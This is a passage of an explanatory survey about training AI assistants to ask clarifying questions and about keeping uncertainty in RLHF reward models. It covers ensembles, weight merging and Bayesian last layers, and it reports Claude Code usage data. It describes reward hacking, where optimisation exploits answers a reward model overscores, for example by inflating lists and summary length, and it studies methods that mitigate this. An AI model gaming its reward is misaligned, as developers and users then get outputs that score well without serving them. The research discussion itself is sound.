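Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to chatbots. Designers would collect task descriptions, have one language model play a user with one of these tasks, and reward the assistant if another model judged the task complete. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about anything the user had left out.

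Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much such training depends on the simulated user. They trained copies of one small language model in conversations with different simulators, each of which had an intent that the assistant couldn't see. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons against the small model before this training, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the other simulator won 58%.

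Models role-playing as users tend to write clear, cooperative messages, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Using more computation to run a larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but enlarging the simulator trained on real messages did, raising the assistant's win rate over the original from 68% to 75% on a benchmark of real requests.

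In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to ask questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own version of that description. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. When allowed one question per missing detail, the original model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model 78%. Without questions, both recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

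The improvement also appeared in tests with people. Over 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to reproduce pictures by describing them and answering questions for as long as they liked.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words of dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 s | 440 s |
| Tokens generated by the model | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in the final image's similarity to the picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

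The trained model asked fewer questions, but they were about 21 words longer and the answers were longer too, so there wasn't less to read and write.

Learning when to stop asking was harder. In the human study, the assistant asked a question every turn and the participant decided when to end. When the trained model made that decision in simulations, it stopped too early, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. Its training had always fixed the number of questions, and the reward included no penalty for asking. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) states numerical penalties in the prompt during training, so that a single model learns to adjust its behaviour to different penalties instead of having one built into its weights.

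### A few guesses in plain language

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and use a separate procedure, called REVOIR, to decide whether to ask the user for clarification. Suppose a user asks, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" The film has several versions, with different actors.

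1. The model writes five guesses about what the user means, such as the 1947 original or the 1994 remake.
2. It scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights of an approximate belief.
3. It drafts an answer and scores it against each guess. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
4. It writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each of the five intents, updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores that.
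5. It asks the best question if the average score after the reply, minus the cost of asking, is higher than the value of acting now.

With five questions and five intents, the assistant simulates 25 replies per decision, and after each one it forms a new belief and a new answer. If every step took a separate call to the model, one decision would need about 300 calls. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report tokens instead of calls. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, a whole conversation used 10,600 to 21,500 tokens, compared with 2,600 for ordinary prompting. Those totals are too low for 300 separate calls per decision, so either many steps share a call or the count omits some steps.

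The procedure looks only one question ahead, so it can compromise too soon. Suppose there are four equally likely goals, each yes-or-no question rules out two of them, and the rewards are the same as in the A-or-B problem. After one question, two goals remain, serving either is worth 0 on average, and the best action is still to compromise. The first question therefore seems useless, and the assistant compromises immediately for 3, although asking two questions and then serving the right goal would be worth about 7.1.

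### Value of information against reduction of uncertainty

Many assistants choose questions by their information gain about the user's goal as a whole. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a related measure, the amount by which the user's reply raises the probability of the true goal.

As in the earlier example of the shop, such measures can favour irrelevant questions. Suppose the A-or-B user is also equally likely to prefer a red or a blue cup, but the colour doesn't affect the reward. Asking about the cup yields 1 bit of information, while asking about A or B yields only 0.97, so an assistant that maximises information gain asks about the cup, although the value of that information is 0.

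Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their method. If the reward for ending with belief b is log b(θ), the expected reward is

Σ b(θ) log b(θ) = −H(b)

where H is the entropy. The benefit of asking is then exactly the expected fall in entropy. Maximising information gain therefore amounts to assuming that the user cares only about how certain the assistant is. That assumption can still help a planner that looks one step ahead. In the problem with four goals, each question yields 1 bit, so an assistant that seeks information would ask both and do better than REVOIR.

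The researchers tested both versions on ambiguous factual questions, with one language model playing the user and another scoring the final answer from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR reached 0.553 after an average of 5.6 questions. The version that maximised information gain asked up to 9 questions and scored at most 0.540. Ordinary prompting scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions and far fewer tokens, so REVOIR's gain in accuracy was small for the extra computation. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and a model given the correct answer to rephrase scored 0.619.

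REVOIR's advantage is clearer when users can correct a wrong answer, because a correction also provides information. With one setting of its costs, REVOIR asked an average of 5.2 questions without corrections and 2.4 with them. Users made 1.2 corrections on average, so they responded 3.6 times in all, and the score rose from 0.550 to 0.569. For the assistant with ordinary prompting, allowing corrections raised the number of user responses from 3.8 to 5.1.

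### Cooking for someone with hidden preferences

The second test was a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepares breakfast for a user with preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried two ways of representing the assistant's beliefs about the user. The first was a list of six guesses about the user's complete set of preferences. The second gave each of 16 separate preferences its own probability, which can represent 65,536 combinations. All the methods used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B.

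| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28% | 29% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompting with reasoning | 36% | 37% | 2 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% | 43% | 10 |
| Always ask | 52% | 51% | 22 |
| REVOIR, complete sets, no examples | 35% | 33% | 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 52% | 50% | 2 |
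| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 59% | 56% | 2 |
| Assistant that knows the preferences | 66% | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned policy while asking about a fifth as many questions. However, its prompt used the familiar users' full preference lists as examples, so the 59% includes cases where the prompt already contained the right list. The 56% for new users is a fairer measure.

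How the assistant represented its belief mattered as much as its rule for asking. Without examples, REVOIR did no better than ordinary prompting when it guessed complete sets of preferences, but it gained about 17 points when it tracked preferences separately. AssistanceZero makes the same simplification by predicting each block separately. This simplification works well when parts of a goal contribute independently to the reward, but less well when they have to fit together, as the dates, flights and hotel of a trip do.

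REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, because its method can't yet handle questions mixed with actions that don't end the task. An assistant that could ask later might wait to ask which milk to use until it found two kinds in the kitchen.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Reasoning for longer before answering may not help a model recognize when to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort on the ambiguous questions. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models followed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers, not to check whether they have understood the question. They tested only small reasoning models, so larger ones may behave differently.

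Training can instead reduce how much a model reasons. In the image task, the model that Pranav M R and colleagues trained to ask useful questions generated about 1,550 fewer tokens of hidden reasoning per round, even after adjusting for the number of questions.

Answering an ambiguous question directly can work better than asking for clarification. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned and answered directly, it scored higher than any of the methods that could ask. It answered the Santa question by listing four productions and their actors. The scoring favoured this approach because it didn't penalise length, but many people would be happy with such an answer. Like the compromise in the A-or-B problem, the list serves every likely user fairly well without the assistant finding out which one is asking. An assistant can't cover every possibility this way when it has to book one of four trips.

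### Users who don't behave as the model expects

REVOIR relies on a user model too, since a language model has to predict how someone with each intent would reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it with a simulated user who brushed off 20% of questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly", which REVOIR's user model did not account for. It was still the most accurate method when its first answer was final. But these replies were merely unhelpful. The test didn't include replies that the assistant would misread, like the polite thanks for the wrong drink, which would make it more confident in the wrong guess.

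The simulated users were also stricter than people. Volunteers who read 89 of the conversations agreed with 64 of the 71 answers the simulated user had accepted, but they would also have accepted 10 of the 18 it had rejected. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than it predicts, and an assistant that acts early and relies on later corrections may leave more mistakes in place. REVOIR has not yet been used with real people.

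### Goals that no guess covers

The true intent may not be among the five guesses, and the assistant can't tell this from the weights. If the guesses score 8, 4, 4, 4 and 0 for fit, their weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. If they all fit badly and score 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the weights are the same. An assistant could keep some probability for "none of these", but it would have to estimate the reward for an intent it can't describe.

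REVOIR can recover from a list that omits the user's intent because the language model may write new guesses after each message. If the user says "I meant the stage musical", the model can add that intent, whereas a planner with a fixed sample of goals could not. However, the assistant has to ask first, and it simulates only users whose intents are already on the list. It therefore underestimates the value of open questions such as "Is there anything else I should know?", whose main benefit is to reveal an intent missing from the list. If all five guesses call for the same action, it assigns no value to asking.

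AssistanceZero's network can represent any arrangement of blocks, so it never rules out a goal. But it learned which arrangements are likely from a collection of houses, and the researchers tested it only on other houses from the same collection. Someone who wanted a bridge might have to correct it many times.

Goals can also change during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to changing goals that no fixed list contains. The assistant records the user's apparent goals in ordinary language, which helped it follow the user's preferences better in three kinds of task than using the conversation alone. The user can also read the record and correct the assistant's beliefs, though the record is only as complete as the model's guesses.

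*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write only text that a language model can predict with high confidence, such as routine code, and then hand control back to the user. The aim is to bring users quickly to a point where they have many options, much like the agent that keeps its options open until someone announces the goal. The assistant doesn't have to guess the user's goal or list the possible ones. But it also does nothing to find out what the user wants, so the user still has to make every choice that the model can't predict from the code so far.

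## Single estimates and distributions in trained reward models

The assistants in the last section estimate what a particular user wants, but developers train most language models more simply. They fit or write one scoring function, then adjust the model until its answers score well. Uncertainty about the objective can affect what the model does only if both steps preserve it, and in the standard method neither does. Researchers have tried to preserve it by training several scoring functions or by attaching an error estimate to one. Their results help test whether developers usually choose a single estimate because it takes less computation.

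### Where the uncertainty disappears

Training on preferences starts with comparisons. A rater sees a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a language model that outputs a number r(x, y) instead of text. They usually assume that the rater prefers y with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training finds the single reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's policy π to maximise

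(average reward) − β × (KL divergence of π from π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this stage and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). If a program can grade the outcome, for example by running tests on code, developers can write the scoring function themselves and skip the reward model.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. A's fitted score then exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model produced A and B equally often before training and β is 0.1, the trained model produces A 98% of the time.

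The score of 0.41 would be the same whether 6 of 10 raters chose A or 6,000 of 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −0.9 to 1.7 with ten raters and from 0.37 to 0.45 with 10,000. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating this kind of uncertainty, points out that standard reward models leave it out. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier researchers modelled uncertainty about preferences when they learned the reward, but then discarded it when they optimised the policy.

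Comparisons also don't record how strongly each rater prefers one option to another. Raters who want A prefer it to the compromise, and raters who want B prefer the compromise to A, so A beats the compromise by 60% to 40%. The fitted reward model therefore ranks A first, as the most probable estimate does, but the mean reward function would rank the compromise first, by 3 to 2.

Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model as well. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to give

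r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one subtracts their rewards, and developers can fit the policy to the comparisons directly. The trained policy still implies one reward function. To recover some uncertainty, one can switch off random parts of the network several times and see how much the implied reward changes, which is one of the methods that *RewardUQ* compares.

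### Combining several reward models

A single reward model scores some answers too highly, and optimisation tends to find those answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trains several reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combines their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the lowest score is the maximin rule from the section on worst-case planning.

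| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 6, 6, 6, −4 | 4 | −4 | 2.4 |
| Y | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean favours X, while the two cautious rules favour Y because one model strongly objects to X.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula:

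−β log( average of exp(−r/β) )

The exact formula gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score as β approaches 0. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus a variance penalty, which is the variance divided by 2β. For answer X with β = 10, the exact formula gives 3.0, and the mean minus the penalty is 3.2. With β = 0.5, the exact formula gives −3.2, but the mean minus the penalty is −12, far below any of the five scores.

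The formula is derived by imagining an adversary who can make low rewards more probable but is penalised for distorting the distribution. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation in which the signs are reversed, so that uncertainty raises an answer's score. Uncertainty alone doesn't determine which adjustment a developer should make. If the belief were correct and the aim were to maximise expected reward, the developer should make no adjustment. The case for lowering the scores of uncertain answers is that the belief may be badly wrong about unusual answers, which optimisation tends to select.

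All of these rules reduce the distribution to one number per answer before the policy learns from it. The policy may then avoid answers that the reward models score differently, but it gains nothing by asking the user which answer is right unless its training lets a later answer depend on the reply.

### What ensembles gained

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters so that they could measure the "true" reward of each answer. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its judgements of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped 25% of the judgements to imitate disagreement between people.

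In their first test, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble selected the one it scored highest. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the true reward by up to about 30% over a single model, or 75% with flipped judgements. In the latter case, selecting by the mean score eventually gave worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but selecting by either of the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation with a β of 0.01, whereas a single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which limited its performance.

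Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times for each of three tasks. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data the models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they agreed with human judgements of summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

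The researchers then used these models to choose the best of many summaries. They used a larger reward model to judge how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy.

| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, each pretrained separately | 90% |

The mean usually did as well as the more cautious rules, or nearly so, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

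Even in the most varied ensembles, the members shared some mistakes. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so their scores did not reveal the mistakes.

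Coste and colleagues say that ensembles take relatively little compute because the members are copies of an already pretrained model. That is reasonable for their small reward models, since five models of 44 million parameters have 220 million in total, about a sixth as many as the policy. Five of the largest reward models they tested, with 1.3 billion parameters each, have more than four times as many parameters as the policy, and each must score every answer during training. Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles also need five pretraining runs instead of one.

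### Merging an ensemble into one model

An ensemble's memory use and scoring time grow in proportion to its number of members. To keep the benefits of an ensemble without this growth, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model with slightly different settings, then averaged their weights. The merged model scores an answer as fast as a single model does. Averaging the weights of several neural networks would normally produce a useless one, but models that share their pretraining stay similar enough for the average to work. On unfamiliar summaries, the merged model was about as accurate as averaging the separate models' scores.

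A policy trained with a merger of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single model, as judged by a larger language model. The researchers tested ordinary ensembles with only two members "for computational reasons". Merging two models also led to better policies than using an ensemble of two, so the benefits of merging were not limited to saving computation.

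Ramé and colleagues' explanation is that merging suppresses the quirks of individual training runs. In a simplified model where a fraction p of the runs learn to use some feature of an answer, that feature's weight is proportional to p in the ensemble's average score but to p² in the merged model's score. If 90% of runs learn one feature and 10% learn another, the ratio of their weights is 9:1 in the ensemble and 81:1 in the merged model. This would also explain why merged models memorised fewer of the wrong labels when the researchers deliberately corrupted a quarter of the labels.

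The merged model produces only one score, so it can't show where its members' scores would have differed. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this loss and warn that if each member relies on the length of a summary, the merged model probably will too.

### Keeping a distribution cheaply

The reward models in an ensemble can share most of their weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives each member its own final layer on top of one shared network and takes the lowest score. Other researchers add a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, for each member. Adapters also take extra memory and computing time, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a method that needs no ensemble.

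A Bayesian last layer goes further and uses one network with a distribution over the weights of its final layer. The network turns a prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, z, and the final layer computes the reward as θᵀz, so its weights are the reward parameter θ. Instead of keeping only the best-fitting θ, the method approximates the belief by a normal distribution centred on it. The uncertainty of an answer's reward is

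u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ describe the preferred and rejected answers, and λ comes from the prior. (This is a simplified version, which gives every comparison equal weight.) Suppose that there are two features, politeness and legal accuracy, and λ is 1. If 99 comparisons differ by one unit of politeness and not at all in accuracy, H has entries of 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A unit of politeness then adds a reward with an uncertainty of 0.1, while a unit of legal accuracy has an uncertainty of 1, because no rater has compared answers that differ in it.

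Computing u takes on the order of d² operations, or about 17 million with 4,096 features. A network with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it processes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds the calculation to a reward model after its ordinary training. The model's final layer has only about 512 parameters, and the uncertainty helps determine which comparisons to show raters.

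A direct formula for the uncertainty also avoids the errors of a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues note that a variance estimated from five scores has a typical relative error of about 71%. By the same calculation, reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 reward models. However, the Bayesian last layer treats the network's features as fixed, so it can't represent the differences between pretraining runs that mattered most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

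*RewardUQ* compares four of these methods on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It tests the adapter ensemble and the method that switches off parts of the network only up to 4 billion, because they need much more computation. The Bayesian last layer does best in most settings, but not all, and the model's size and earlier training matter more than the choice of method. The comparison measures accuracy and calibration without training any policies, so it doesn't show which method best prevents reward hacking.

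*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a model cautiously on recorded preferences, by keeping it closer to its starting point, can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on its own answers.

### Does cost explain the single estimate?

The computation a method requires affects whether developers try it. Reducing computation was one of the main reasons for merging ensembles, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes the extra computation for ensembles as prohibitive when large language models train on their own fresh answers. It instead proposes one reward model that outputs calibrated intervals. Computation is probably not the main obstacle to using distributions, though, because *RewardUQ* found in February 2026 that most approaches still relied on single estimates, even after a Bayesian last layer had made distributions possible with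 little extra computation. Estimating a distribution also requires separate computation from planning with one over many steps, which none of these reward-model methods attempts.

Another possible explanation for using single estimates is that the model usually gets no new information to plan around. In single-turn training, it reads a prompt, writes one answer and receives a reward. It learns nothing more about the user before answering, so by the theorem on averaging rewards, the mean reward function is enough. To test whether this or the computation required explains the choice, one could give a developer a distribution over rewards that takes no extra computation to use, and check whether it helps only when training includes several turns.

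The existing evidence partly fits this explanation. The mean was best or nearly best in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that averaging over a Bayesian last layer gives exactly the same training update as a single reward model. In that case, a developer who wants only the mean has no reason to compute the distribution, even if doing so takes little compute. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model over several turns with a simulated user whose intent was hidden, and the model learned to ask useful questions without an explicit belief about that intent.

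In Coste and colleagues' results with flipped judgements, however, cautious rules beat the mean even with single answers. The theorem assumes a correct belief, which five models trained on the same faulty data don't provide. The theorem also doesn't justify the particular function that developers fit, because a reward model trained on pairwise choices can rank answers differently from the mean reward function, as the A-or-B comparisons showed.

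A lack of realistic user models could also keep developers from training assistants over several turns. If this is the obstacle, better data about users should improve assistants more than extra computation does. Suh and colleagues' results suggest this, since a larger simulated user improved the assistant significantly only when the simulated user had been trained on real people's messages. However, they tested only one small assistant model.

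Raters and benchmarks may also favour immediate answers. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer a direct answer to a clarifying question. With β = 0.1, a model that asked half the time before training would ask about 12% of the time afterwards. Researchers could test this directly by having raters judge the same conversations twice, after the first reply and at the end. If a model trained on the later judgements asked more questions with the same amount of computation, the incentive would be the cause. The evidence so far is indirect. Lists grew from 8% to half of all answers, which shows how strongly training can amplify a habit that reward models favour. The scoring in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests of REVOIR also favoured a long direct answer over asking.

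Finally, developers may avoid ensembles because the members make the same mistakes, which would limit the benefit of adding members even with unlimited compute. Coste and colleagues found little difference between four members and five. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that growing an ensemble removes independent errors but leaves any bias its members share. Suppose each score has a shared error and an independent one, both with a standard deviation of 1. The typical total error is 1.41 with one model and 1.10 with five, and it stays above 1 however many models the developer adds.

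This explanation is hard to separate completely from the amount of computation used, because the separately pretrained models, which shared fewer errors, also take the most computation to train. A developer with unlimited computing power could train many of them, but Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained ensembles still rewarded lists and long summaries. More computation wouldn't remove a bias that comes from the preference data.

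### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, including how often it asks them questions, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%.

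Anthropic also used Claude to sort the reasons for these stops.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In 59% of cases, the agent stopped to find out what the user wanted or would allow. The other listed reasons concern facts or access, which an agent could need even if it knew the goal perfectly.

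Anthropic writes that "we train Claude to ask clarifying questions when facing ambiguous tasks", and encourages other developers to do the same. Claude Code also requires the user to approve each action by default, whatever the model would have done on its own. New users turn on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Even with automatic approval on, the agent asks for clarification when it needs to, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry.

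Anthropic interprets the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Testing for these errors would require comparing the results of similar tasks with and without a question. The number of questions isn't enough, because a perfect planner would also ask more often when a task leaves more unclear.

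The value of asking a question also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built with Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. Most of these agents' mistakes are therefore more like a misplaced block in the house-building game than a wrong serving in the A-or-B problem. A user who can easily undo a bad guess may prefer an agent that tries something before asking.
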